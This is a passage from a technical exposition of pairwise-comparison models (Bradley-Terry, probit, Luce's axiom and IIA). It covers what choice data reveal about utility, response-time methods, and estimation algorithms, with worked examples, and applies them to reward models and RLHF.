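Pairwise probabilities do not determine the probabilities of whole rankings. Suppose a judge works from the bottom up, picking the worst remaining item each time with probability proportional to $1/s_i$. Every pairwise probability stays the same, but the ranking A, B, C now has probability $1/2.25 \times 1/1.25 = 0.356$. Anyone who fits Plackett-Luce to rankings therefore assumes that judges fill them in from the top down.

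### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's axiom is a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The best-known objection involves a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its color. Under the axiom, driving and taking the blue bus must remain equally likely. The two buses are also equally attractive, so each of the three options gets a probability of one third, and the predicted probability of driving falls from a half to a third. A more sensible prediction is that the commuter still drives half the time and splits the rest between the buses.

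The probit model avoids this problem and keeps the car's share near a half only if its noise is correlated between the buses, as it was between the two bicycles. If the noise is independent and identically distributed, three options of equal utility each get a third of the choices, whether or not the noise is Gaussian.

Pairwise data can test one implication of IIA, that odds multiply along chains. With $n$ items, this gives $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ independent constraints, or 36 for ten items. The pony and bicycle example violates these constraints, but the car and bus example satisfies them because all three pairs split evenly. Those even splits are compatible with each option being chosen a third of the time when all three are offered, and also with the car being chosen half the time and each bus a quarter. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires data on choices among all three options.

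In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, IIA means something different: the group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a policy trained by RLHF on two options almost always produced the one that the majority preferred. When the data also included a third option, the policy switched almost entirely to the other of the original two. Fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities always satisfy Luce's condition, but comparisons with a third option can change the fitted utilities of the first two and so violate the social choice condition.

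### What larger choice sets do to a reward model

Developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses, but they could also ask people to choose the best of several. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this reverses the result. In it, 60% of people prefer one kind of response, 40% prefer another, and nobody cares about differences within a kind. If everyone chooses among two responses of the popular kind and one of the other, the three responses get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. A model that assumes IIA then gives the minority's response the higher utility, by $\log(4/3)$, or about 0.29. With one response of each kind, it gives the popular one the higher utility, by $\log(3/2)$, or about 0.41.

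They found the same reversal in a trained reward model. The prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and the responses were concise ones from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and was instructed to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one otherwise. When the training data consisted of pairs, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test cases. When each training question offered three GPT-4 responses and one from GPT-3.5, accuracy fell below 50%, although the simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time. Because the experiment used only one prompt and simulated annotators, it shows that the failure can occur but doesn't measure how common it is.

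Xu and colleagues suggest splitting each larger choice into several pairwise ones, but warn that this may have its own flaws. Splitting would not help in their three-response example. If the chosen response counts as beating each of the others, each popular response beats the minority's response in 30% of cases and loses to it in 40%, so the utilities are the same as before. Asking each person for a full ranking would fix the problem, since 60% of people would then rank both popular responses above the minority's response.

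Xu and colleagues also say that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual procedure, which fits a reward model to pairs and then trains a language model to score highly on it. The flaw can matter in other methods that use pairs, such as inclusive learning, which treats the probability a language model gives a response as that response's strength. If 60% of people prefer one idea to another, each wording of the popular idea should be 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other. With ten wordings of each, the model expresses the popular idea 60% of the time. If the other idea has a hundred wordings, the figure drops to 13%. They expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to phrase them.

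### How close the two links are

Logistic and probit utilities are in different units, so comparing them directly is misleading. If one probit unit is set equal to about 1.7 logistic units, the win probabilities under the two models never differ by more than about 0.01. Another way to match the scales is to use the utility difference that gives an 80% chance of winning as the unit in both models. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 80%, so that A is two units ahead of C. Bradley-Terry multiplies the two odds of 4 to 1 to get 16 to 1, a 94.1% chance that A beats C. The probit model doubles $\Phi^{-1}(0.8) = 0.842$ and gives $\Phi(1.683)$, or 95.4%.

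| Lead in steps | Favourite wins, Bradley-Terry | Favourite wins, probit | Upsets, Bradley-Terry | Upsets, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 66.3% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 95.4% | 1 in 17 | 1 in 22 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 99.4% | 1 in 65 | 1 in 173 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 99.96% | 1 in 257 | 1 in 2,600 |

Telling 94.1% from 95.4% takes a lot of data. If the 80% rates are known exactly, a test at the usual 5% significance level requires about 2,500 comparisons of A with C to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the 80% rates also have to be estimated from the data, the test requires roughly 4,000 comparisons of each of the three pairs. Few studies compare any single pair that often, although a large data set can pool evidence from many pairs.

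Hamilton and colleagues, citing Chambers and Cox (1967) and Stern (1992), report that fitted Bradley-Terry and probit models are usually very similar. Stern's earlier paper, *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (1990), places both in a single family. Two players score points at random, each at their own rate, and the first to reach $r$ points wins. With $r = 1$, each player's probability of winning is their share of the combined rate, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. As $r$ grows, the model approaches probit.

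Rankings can be even less sensitive to the link than probabilities are. Ali and Aslam (2020), in *Paired Comparisons Modeling using t-Distribution with Bayesian Analysis*, ranked four statistics journals by how often they cited one another, using links based on $t$-distributions with tails ranging from very heavy to nearly Gaussian. Every link gave the same order, though four journals are an easy case. The links with fairly heavy tails fitted best. When one standard link fits poorly, the other may fit poorly too. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, found that both standard links fitted small groups of chatbots on a public leaderboard, but both clearly failed to fit once the group reached 21.

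### Upsets and wrong labels

The two models differ most on lopsided pairs. At a lead of four steps, the probit model predicts about a tenth as many upsets as Bradley-Terry does. This matters for estimating the probability of a rare upset, or for predicting a match between a very strong and a very weak item that have never met. If only direct comparisons connect two items, either model can reproduce the observed share of wins exactly. The choice of model matters when other comparisons have already established how far apart the items are.

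Wrong labels create the same kind of conflict. If annotators press the wrong button 1% of the time, then at a distance of four steps those errors alone produce about 2.6 times as many upsets as Bradley-Terry predicts and 26 times as many as probit predicts. Fitting either model to these labels usually pulls the two items closer together to account for the extra upsets.

The gradient of the loss shows how hard each answer pulls. Let $x$ be the winner's utility minus the loser's, so that $x$ is negative for an upset. Training minimises $-\log F(x)$, and the size of its slope is

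$$1 - \sigma(x) \quad \text{for the logistic link}, \qquad \frac{\varphi(x)}{\Phi(x)} \quad \text{for the probit link}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The logistic slope is 0.5 when the items are tied and can never exceed 1. However wrong a label looks, it pulls at most twice as hard as an answer about two tied items. The probit slope keeps growing, roughly in proportion to the size of the error. For an upset at four steps it is 4.5 times its value at a tie, and at five steps 5.5 times.

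The logistic link is therefore the safer default for data with careless labels, but enough wrong labels will still compress the utilities, since the pull of an upset levels off rather than fading as the upset becomes more extreme. If a known share $\epsilon$ of the labels is reversed at random, it is better to include this in the model and fit $\epsilon + (1 - 2\epsilon)F(x)$. With either link, the pull of an extreme upset then fades towards zero.

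The choice between the two models often comes down to convenience. The logistic function has a simple formula and gradient, which suits training neural networks. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which uses pairwise choices to find a user's preferred language model, adopts the probit link because it combines easily with Gaussian process priors and gives well-calibrated uncertainty. The paper also says that Bradley-Terry models mainly yield point estimates. This describes how people tend to use the models better than it describes the models themselves, since Fang and colleagues cite Bayesian methods built on the Gumbel representation.

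### Other links in preference training

Recent work on training language models has mostly considered alternatives to choosing between the logistic and probit links. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) notes that most methods of reinforcement learning from preferences assume a known link, and proposes a method that does not. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, measured how much a wrong link can worsen results. He compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which assumes the logistic link and trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, with methods that estimate the link or avoid specifying it.

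In Kallus's simulations, the true link was an average of two logistic curves that he gradually moved apart. All the methods did well when the curves coincided. As the curves separated, DPO earned less and less reward, while the two methods that estimate the link did much better. The final link was far from logistic. A response with a reward advantage of 0.5 won only 51% of comparisons, down from 88% when the curves coincided, although an advantage of 2.5 still won 99%. A small test with the language model Qwen3 showed a similar pattern, but it had only four runs per setting, and he advises reading it qualitatively. These results are a reason to check the shape of the link, but they don't favor probit, which would also have trouble with judges who barely notice small differences and then respond sharply to large ones.

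*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) relaxes the noise assumption instead. Its reward model learns a distribution over ratings for each response, and Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every distribution is a Gumbel curve of the same shape. A learned distribution can have two peaks, for example when half the annotators love a response and half hate it. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models on standard benchmarks. But the new model also produces scores differently from those models, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the more flexible noise.

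## What pairwise choices reveal about utility, and what they leave open

Even with the correct link function and unlimited data, pairwise choices determine utilities only up to an additive constant and only in units of the judge's noise.

### No fixed zero

Only differences in utility affect the predictions, so adding the same constant to every utility leaves the predictions unchanged. Utilities of 3, 1 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 103, 101 and 100. Analysts choose the zero point by convention, for example by setting one item's utility to 0 or making all the utilities sum to 0.

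*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a reward model's scores are also determined only up to an additive constant. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this constant can even differ for every prompt, because each training comparison is between two responses to the same prompt and the loss therefore depends only on differences within a prompt. Suppose a reward model gives two answers to a cooking question scores of 5 and 4, and two answers to a legal question scores of 1 and −2. Adding 10 to both legal scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss provides no evidence that the cooking answers are better. In practice, one network scores all the prompts, so the constants are not independent, but their relationship comes from the network's design and training rather than from the pairwise choices.

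Adding a constant to every score for a prompt is harmless when the scores are used only to choose between responses to that prompt. In the usual form of RLHF, the ideal policy gives a response a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. The constant multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, so it cancels when the weights are normalized. It also cancels when developers compare two models' average scores on the same prompts, but not when they use raw scores to find the prompts that a model handles worst.

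### The noise sets the unit

Suppose that we could measure an item's value to a judge, $v_i$, in some outside unit, and that the judge's momentary impression is $v_i + \tau\varepsilon_i$, where $\tau$ is the amount of noise. Then

$$p(i, j) = F\left(\frac{v_i - v_j}{\tau}\right)$$

Doubling all the values and the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged. The fitted utilities therefore estimate $v_i/\tau$, so a more consistent judge looks the same as one with stronger preferences.

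For example, Ana and Ben value three essays identically, at 4.4, 2.2 and 0, but Ben is tired and his noise is twice as large. With the logistic link, they choose as follows:

| Pair | Gap in value | Ana picks the better essay | Ben picks the better essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 2.2 | 90% | 75% |
| Y against Z | 2.2 | 90% | 75% |
| X against Z | 4.4 | 98.8% | 90% |

A Bradley-Terry fit to Ana's choices gives utilities of 4.4, 2.2 and 0. A fit to Ben's gives 2.2, 1.1 and 0, as if he cared half as much. But a third judge who was as consistent as Ana and had utilities half as large would answer exactly as Ben does, so collecting more choices would not show whether Ben cares less or is less consistent. The relative sizes of the gaps are the same in both fits, with Y halfway between X and Z. This result depends on the assumption that each judge's noise is the same for every pair, which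 Case III of the probit model relaxes.

The utilities can also reflect other features of a judge. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers judges who only partly attend to the responses and otherwise fall back on a default, such as a liking for familiar formats or short answers. Without further assumptions, the choices do not determine reward, attention and defaults separately. Bradley-Terry scores can represent some defaults perfectly, so even an exact fit may reverse the ranking the judge would reach after careful thought.

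### From "chosen 90% of the time" to "much better"

People often read a high choice rate as a strong preference. The inference needs four premises:

1. The judge would choose A over B in 90% of comparisons.
2. The choices result from a utility difference plus noise, so that $F(u_A - u_B) = 0.9$. With the logistic link, the difference is 2.2.
3. The noise is as large for this pair as for the other pairs under discussion.
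4. If a difference is large relative to the noise, the judge cares about it a lot.

The choice rate is often unknown. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, so the rate has to come from the model. The assumption of equal noise is also doubtful, since two similar options can share most of their noise, as the two bicycles did.

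The most questionable premise is that people choose less noisily when they care more about the difference between the options. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. People would choose each improvement nearly 100% of the time, so Bradley-Terry assigns them the same importance.

A rival interpretation is that choice rates measure how easily people can tell two options apart. This is the natural reading in psychophysics, where the method began. If someone picks the heavier of two weights 90% of the time, we conclude that they can feel the difference, not that it matters to them. Similarly, almost everyone would choose the better-paid of two otherwise identical jobs, even if it paid only a dollar more.

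Choice rates can still be a rough guide to preference strength when the options differ in many ways, because a small overall advantage is easy to miss. In the repeated chatbot comparisons described earlier, people were also more consistent when they had stated a stronger preference. But the spelling example shows that choice rates can be a very poor guide to strength across different kinds of comparison. Measuring strength more reliably requires other evidence.

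### Response times

The time people take to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is. *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) reports that people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. In *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times*, subjects chose between money now and money later. Estimates of how steeply they discounted the future were nearly identical from choices alone and from response times alone. The method works because people take longest when two options are almost equally attractive. The match is good evidence that response times locate the point of indifference, but weaker evidence that they measure how much people care.

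The drift-diffusion model gives a formal account. A judge accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a barrier at $+a$, which triggers a choice of the first option, or at $-a$, which triggers a choice of the second. The evidence drifts at an average speed $r$, the difference in reward between the options. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use two standard results for the choice probability and the mean decision time:

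$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2ar}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{a \tanh(ar)}{r}$$

The choice probability is the Bradley-Terry formula with a utility difference of $2ar$, so choices alone reveal only the product $ar$. Decision times add new information. If we code the choice $Y$ as $+1$ or $-1$, its mean is $\tanh(ar)$, and dividing that mean by the mean decision time gives $r/a$.

Suppose two judges each choose the first option 90% of the time. One has a barrier of 1 and a drift of 1.10, and takes 0.73 time units on average. The other has a barrier of 2 and a drift of 0.55, and takes 2.91. Their times show that the slower judge has a weaker preference and makes up for it by being more cautious.

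Even with response times, utility is still measured in units of the noise, because doubling the drift, the barrier and the noise in the evidence together changes neither the choices nor the times. If Ben's evidence is noisier than Ana's and they are otherwise alike, he will still appear to have weaker preferences. Response times don't fully answer the discriminability objection either, since an obvious spelling error should produce choices that are both fast and unanimous.

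Response times are more clearly useful for lopsided pairs. With a barrier of 1, a rise in the choice probability from 99% to 99.9% is hard to detect from choices, because people so rarely choose the less preferred item, but it cuts the mean decision time by about a third, from 0.43 to 0.29. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when reward is linear in an item's features, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method avoids this growth. An earlier paper, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), used the same psychological model for a learner that selects its own questions. Sawarni and colleagues extend the approach to neural networks and previously collected data. However, their tests used response times simulated from the drift-diffusion model itself, so the tests do not show whether real annotators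 behave this way.

Some results need weaker assumptions. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that if the noise is symmetric, response times can reveal which option people prefer in pairs that nobody was asked about. If choice probabilities also depend only on utility differences, response times can be used to predict how often people will choose each option in a new pair.

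Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried real response times. Their method assumes only that a given annotator chooses faster when the preference is stronger, among texts of similar length. It sorts those comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score differences. They trained on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison, and tested other signals of strength in the same way. The scores below are averages over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models on new data:

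| Signal of strength | Score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2 |
| Agreement between the four annotators | 55.6 |

Response times did no better than a random order. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because the recorded times included other work, such as writing justifications. The small gain from stated strength was not statistically significant. Agreement helped, but it partly measures how many people share a preference rather than how strongly they hold it. So far, the evidence for using response times to train language models comes mainly from simulations and from psychology experiments with simpler choices.

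### Stated strength and lotteries

Researchers can also ask people how strong a preference is. Whitfill and Slocum had five people look at over 25,000 pairs of responses and say how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. This took roughly 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. The stated amount was 6.34 in the study's units for a pair in which the worse response was just an error message, and 0.13 for a pair of adequate definitions of the nuclear family.

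A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since the first model was trained on the same kind of data it was tested on. The distribution of the amounts isn't logistic, but this doesn't contradict Bradley-Terry, contrary to the paper's argument, because Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise within each pair and doesn't restrict how utility differences vary from pair to pair. The amounts are also a limited measure of utility, because nobody actually paid and a dollar is not worth the same to everyone.

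Lotteries measure relative strength without asking for a number. Let A be a response with sound medical advice, B the same response with a spelling error, and C a response with dangerous advice. Offer the judge a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability $q$ and C otherwise. If the judge maximises expected utility and is indifferent between the two, then

$$u_B = q\,u_A + (1 - q)\,u_C, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{u_A - u_B}{u_B - u_C} = \frac{1 - q}{q}$$

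A judge who is indifferent at $q = 0.999$ considers the danger 999 times as important as the spelling error, even though direct comparisons would be unanimous in both cases. If the noise is symmetric, choices split evenly at the point of indifference however noisy the judge is, so the unit of utility no longer depends on the noise. This method assumes that judges maximize expected utility. People violate that assumption in well-known ways and tend to handle very small probabilities poorly.

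### When the estimates are finite

To put all items on one utility scale, the comparison graph must also be connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links every pair of items. If judges compare wines only with wines and cheeses only with cheeses, we can add the same constant to every cheese's utility without changing the fit. A reward model's training data has the same problem across prompts, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt.

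Even if the comparison graph is connected, the likelihood has no maximum when one group of items wins every comparison against the rest. Raising all of that group's utilities by the same amount leaves the predictions within each group unchanged and makes the observed wins between groups more probable, however high the utilities already are.

The simplest case has two items. Suppose A beats B in all ten comparisons, and let $x = u_A - u_B$. The likelihood is $\sigma(x)^{10}$, which keeps rising:

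| Difference $x$ | Probability that A wins once | Likelihood of ten wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.281 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.935 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9995 |

If B had won one of the ten comparisons, the estimate would be $\log 9$, about 2.2, instead of infinity. The infinite estimate therefore doesn't show that the judge overwhelmingly prefers A. A judge who picks A only 80% of the time has an 11% chance of picking it ten times in a row.

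The Bradley-Terry estimates are finite and unique, apart from the choice of zero, if and only if each group has at least one win over the other however we divide the items into two groups (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026, *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*). Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other item. L. R. Ford gave this general condition in 1957, and Hamilton and colleagues adopt it in their survey.

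When the data give no finite estimate, Fang and colleagues recommend a penalty on large utilities or a prior distribution. Either gives a finite estimate, but one that depends heavily on the analyst's choice of penalty or prior. If A wins all ten comparisons, a normal prior on the utility difference $x$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a most probable difference of 1.6, or an 84% chance that A wins. With a standard deviation of 3, the figures are 3.3 and 96%. This problem occurs throughout the training data for reward models, because a pair with only one label is always unanimous. Kaufmann and colleagues credit the smoothness of neural networks with keeping the differences finite, but the problem returns in direct preference optimisation.

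### What different uses require

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, offer a general test for whether such ambiguity matters. Consider all the reward functions that the data cannot tell apart. If they all lead to the same result in a particular use, the ambiguity is harmless there. Applied to pairwise choices, the test gives different answers for different uses:

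| Use | What it requires | Do pairwise choices supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best response to a prompt | An ordering | Yes, for any increasing link function |
| Predicting how often one item will beat another | Differences in units of noise | Yes, if the link function is right |
| Weighing a likely gain against a rare disaster | Differences in value | Only if equal noise means equal value |
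| Calling one item twice as good as another | A meaningful zero | No |
| Adding up different people's utilities | A common unit | No |

The policy that RLHF produces depends on the differences between scores, divided by $\beta$, and not only on their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so developers can correct for an arbitrary unit by tuning $\beta$. Tuning $\beta$ cannot correct for noise that varies between prompts. If annotators are less consistent on medical questions than on cooking ones, the medical scores will be too close together, and training will put too little weight on medical improvements.

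Ratios of utilities have no meaning unless the scale has a fixed zero. Ana's utilities for essays X and Y are 4.4 and 2.2, which makes X look twice as good. Adding 10 to both changes the ratio to about 1.2 but doesn't change any prediction. In the Bradley-Terry model, the ratio of two items' strengths gives the odds of choosing one over the other, not how many times better it is. Exchange rates between goods, such as those researchers infer from language models, need neither a zero nor a unit if the data include the quantities at which choices split evenly.

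Comparing utilities between people requires a standard that their choices don't provide. Suppose Ana and Ben prefer different essays and care equally, but Ana chooses more consistently. Adding their fitted utilities would then favour her essay. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's stated amounts by that person's standard deviation to give everyone's answers the same spread. That may be a fair rule, but it assumes that everyone cares equally on average, which neither choices nor stated amounts can establish.

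## Estimating one utility per item

When a chain of wins leads from every item to every other, the Bradley-Terry likelihood has a single maximum, which can be found by solving one equation per item. The same equations can be used to calculate how precise the estimates are and which further comparisons would improve them most.

### The likelihood equations

The Bradley-Terry log-likelihood depends only on each item's total wins $w_i$ and the number of meetings $m_{ij}$ for each pair:

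$$\log L = \sum_i w_i u_i - \sum_{i<j} m_{ij} \log(e^{u_i} + e^{u_j})$$

A small rise in $u_i$ increases the first sum at the rate $w_i$. It increases $\log(e^{u_i} + e^{u_j})$ at the rate $e^{u_i}/(e^{u_i} + e^{u_j})$, which is the choice probability $p(i, j)$. The slope of the log-likelihood is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \log L}{\partial u_i} = w_i - \sum_j m_{ij}\,p(i, j)$$

The sum on the right is the number of wins the model predicts for item $i$, given its opponents. Every slope is zero at the maximum, so a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each item's win total.

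Apart from the choice of zero, only one set of utilities can satisfy these equations, because the log-likelihood is concave. To see why, change every utility at once, each at its own constant rate $v_i$. The second derivative of the log-likelihood along this line is

$$-\sum_{i<j} m_{ij}\,p(i, j)\,[1 - p(i, j)]\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the log-likelihood is concave and an ascent method cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. The curvature along a direction $v$ is zero only if $v_i = v_j for every pair that was compared. If the comparison graph is connected, this means that moving along $v$ changes all the utilities by the same amount.

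Standard logistic regression software can fit the Bradley-Terry model. Each comparison becomes a row of data with one column per item, containing $+1$ for the item listed first, $-1$ for the other item and 0 elsewhere. The outcome is 1 if the first item won and 0 otherwise. The analyst drops one item's column, which fixes that item's utility at zero, and leaves out the intercept. The fitted coefficients are then the utilities of the remaining items. Keeping the intercept adds a constant to the log-odds that the first item wins. Analysts use this constant to measure home advantage in sport or an annotator's habit of picking the response on the left.

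Replacing the logistic link with $\Phi$ gives a probit regression on the same table, which fits Case V of Thurstone's model. Its log-likelihood is also concave. Case III is harder to fit because each utility difference must be divided by $\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}$, which is also unknown. The model is therefore not a regression on fixed columns, and its log-likelihood need not be concave, so an algorithm may stop at a local maximum that is not the global one.

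### Solving the A-B-C table

In the invented table, each pair met ten times, and A, B and C won 14, 9 and 7 comparisons in total. Zermelo's algorithm finds the strengths $s_i = e^{u_i}$. In terms of strengths, the condition on wins is $w_i = \sum_j m_{ij}\,s_i/(s_i + s_j)$. Taking $s_i$ outside the sum and dividing gives

$$s_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i}{\sum_j m_{ij}/(s_i + s_j)}$$

The right-hand side still contains the strengths, so the algorithm puts in the current values, computes new ones and repeats. If all three strengths start at 1, every denominator is $10/2 + 10/2 = 10$, and the first pass gives strengths of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.7. In the second pass, A's denominator is $10/2.3 + 10/2.1 = 9.11$, so its strength rises to $14/9.11 = 1.54$.

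If we rescale the strengths so that the utilities sum to zero, they settle at 1.76, 0.87 and 0.65, which correspond to utilities of 0.568, −0.142 and −0.425. The fit reproduces the win totals but not the individual pairs:

| Pair | Actual wins for the first item | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 8 | 6.7 |
| B against C | 7 | 5.7 |
| A against C | 6 | 7.3 |

A's predicted wins are $6.7 + 7.3 = 14$, as required. The prediction for each pair is off by the same 1.3 wins, because with three items the only way to change the results without changing the totals is to shift the same number of wins in each pair around the cycle. The likelihood is $5.6 \times 10^{-9}$, six times its value when all the utilities are equal and about a third of its value if the predictions matched the results exactly. A probit fit gives the same three choice probabilities to two decimal places.

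### A faster iteration

Zermelo's algorithm can be slow on larger problems. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, collects the terms for wins and losses separately before solving for $s_i$. With $w_{ij}$ for the number of times that $i$ beat $j$, this gives

$$s_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j/(s_i + s_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(s_i + s_j)}$$

Newman's algorithm reaches the same solution as Zermelo's in fewer passes. In simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, it took 12 passes on average, compared with about 1,270 for Zermelo's. On five real data sets without ties, the speed-up ranged from 3.4 times for plays in American football to 41 times for judgements of people's ages from photographs. Newton's method is usually faster still for small problems, but its time per step grows with the cube of the number of items.

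Han and colleagues showed in July 2026 that the formula's speed depends on updating the items one after another, with each update using the strengths just computed. If all the items are updated at once, the iteration may never converge.

Updating all strengths simultaneously with Newman's formula can fail to converge, even with two items. Suppose A beats B nine times out of ten. The formula then sets $s_A$ to $9s_B$ and $s_B$ to $s_A/9$. Starting from strengths of 1, a simultaneous update gives 9 and 1/9, so the odds are 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The next update returns both strengths to 1, and the cycle repeats. If A is updated first and B's update uses A's new strength, $s_A$ becomes 9, $s_B$ stays at 1, and the odds are correct after one pass.

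In the A-B-C table, the simultaneous version does converge, but it repeatedly overshoots. These are A's utilities after each pass, starting from equal strengths:

| Pass | Zermelo | Newman, one item at a time | Newman, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.520 | 0.838 |
| 2 | 0.492 | 0.574 | 0.461 |
| 3 | 0.535 | 0.567 | 0.615 |
| Solution | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.568 |

Fang and colleagues add that the simultaneous version is most at risk when the comparison graph is nearly bipartite, meaning that the items split into two groups and almost all comparisons are between the groups. Test results have this structure if we treat each answer as a contest between a student and a question. Zermelo's algorithm converges either way.

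### Priors and penalties

Besides keeping the estimates finite, a prior steadies those for items with few comparisons. A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$ subtracts $\sum_i u_i^2/(2\tau^2)$ from the log-likelihood, which is the ridge penalty of ordinary regression. The condition for the best fit becomes

$$\sum_j m_{ij}\,p(i, j) = w_i - \frac{u_i}{\tau^2}$$

The fit now predicts slightly fewer wins for a strong item than it actually had, and slightly more for a weak one. This correction barely affects an item with thousands of comparisons but can dominate the estimate for an item with three. It also sets the zero point of the utility scale, because adding up the equations for all items makes the utilities sum to zero.

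Newman prefers a logistic prior, which makes every probability of beating an average opponent equally likely. It has the same effect as giving each item one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against that opponent. With this prior, the utilities in the A-B-C table shrink to 0.53, −0.13 and −0.39. If A beats B in all ten comparisons, A's estimated chance of winning the next one is 94%.

### Elo ratings

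The Elo system, which chess organisations use, updates ratings after each game instead of fitting all the results together. If player $i$ has rating $R_i$ and meets player $j$, the new rating is

$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K\,[y - p(i, j)]$$

where $y$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. With $K = 32$, a win between equally rated players is worth 16 points. A player with a 400-point lead gains only 3 points for a win and loses 29 for a defeat.

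For a single game, the slope of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood with respect to $u_i$ is $y - p(i, j)$. Each Elo update is therefore a step of stochastic gradient ascent on the log-likelihood of the latest game, with step size $K$.

Because $K$ does not shrink as games accumulate, the ratings keep fluctuating. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) notes that such online scores do not converge to the true values, whereas a fit to all the data does. The ratings also depend on the order of the games. If two players start with equal ratings and each wins one game, the winner of the second game ends about 3 points ahead, although a Bradley-Terry fit would rate them equally. Giving more weight to recent games makes sense for a chess player who is improving, but not for an item that stays the same.

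### Standard errors

The data determine the utilities more precisely when the log-likelihood curves more sharply at its peak. The information matrix measures this curvature. Its diagonal entry for item $i$ is $\sum_j m_{ij}\,p(i, j)[1 - p(i, j)]$, and its entry for the pair $i, j$ is $-m_{ij}\,p(i, j)[1 - p(i, j)]$. If we fix one item's utility at zero, delete that item's row and column, and invert the remaining matrix, the square roots of the inverse's diagonal entries are the approximate standard errors of the other utilities relative to that item.

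The same kind of matrix describes an electrical network in which each compared pair is joined by a wire with conductance $m_{ij}\,p(i, j)[1 - p(i, j)]$. The variance of the estimated difference between any two items equals the electrical resistance between them, so adding a wire anywhere never increases that variance.

In the A-B-C table, the ten comparisons of A with C have a conductance of $10 \times 0.73 \times 0.27 = 1.97$, which alone would give a standard error of 0.71. The route through B adds 1.16, for a total of 3.13 and a standard error of $1/\sqrt{3.13} = 0.56$. A's estimated lead over C is 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 2.10. The interval includes zero, so these thirty comparisons are not enough to establish that judges prefer A to C.

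This calculation assumes that the model is correct and the comparisons are independent. If each judge makes many comparisons, a bootstrap is safer. The analyst repeatedly draws a random sample of judges with replacement and refits the model, then measures how much the utilities vary across the refits.

### How many comparisons, and between which pairs

One comparison contributes $p(1 - p)$ to the information matrix. This is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair, 0.09 if one item wins 90% of the time, and 0.0099 if it wins 99%. About 25 comparisons of a pair in which one item wins 99% of the time provide as much information as one comparison of an evenly matched pair.

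If two nearly equal items are compared $m$ times, the standard error of their estimated utility difference is about $2/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. A study needs about 780 comparisons of a pair to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level when one item wins 55% of the time.

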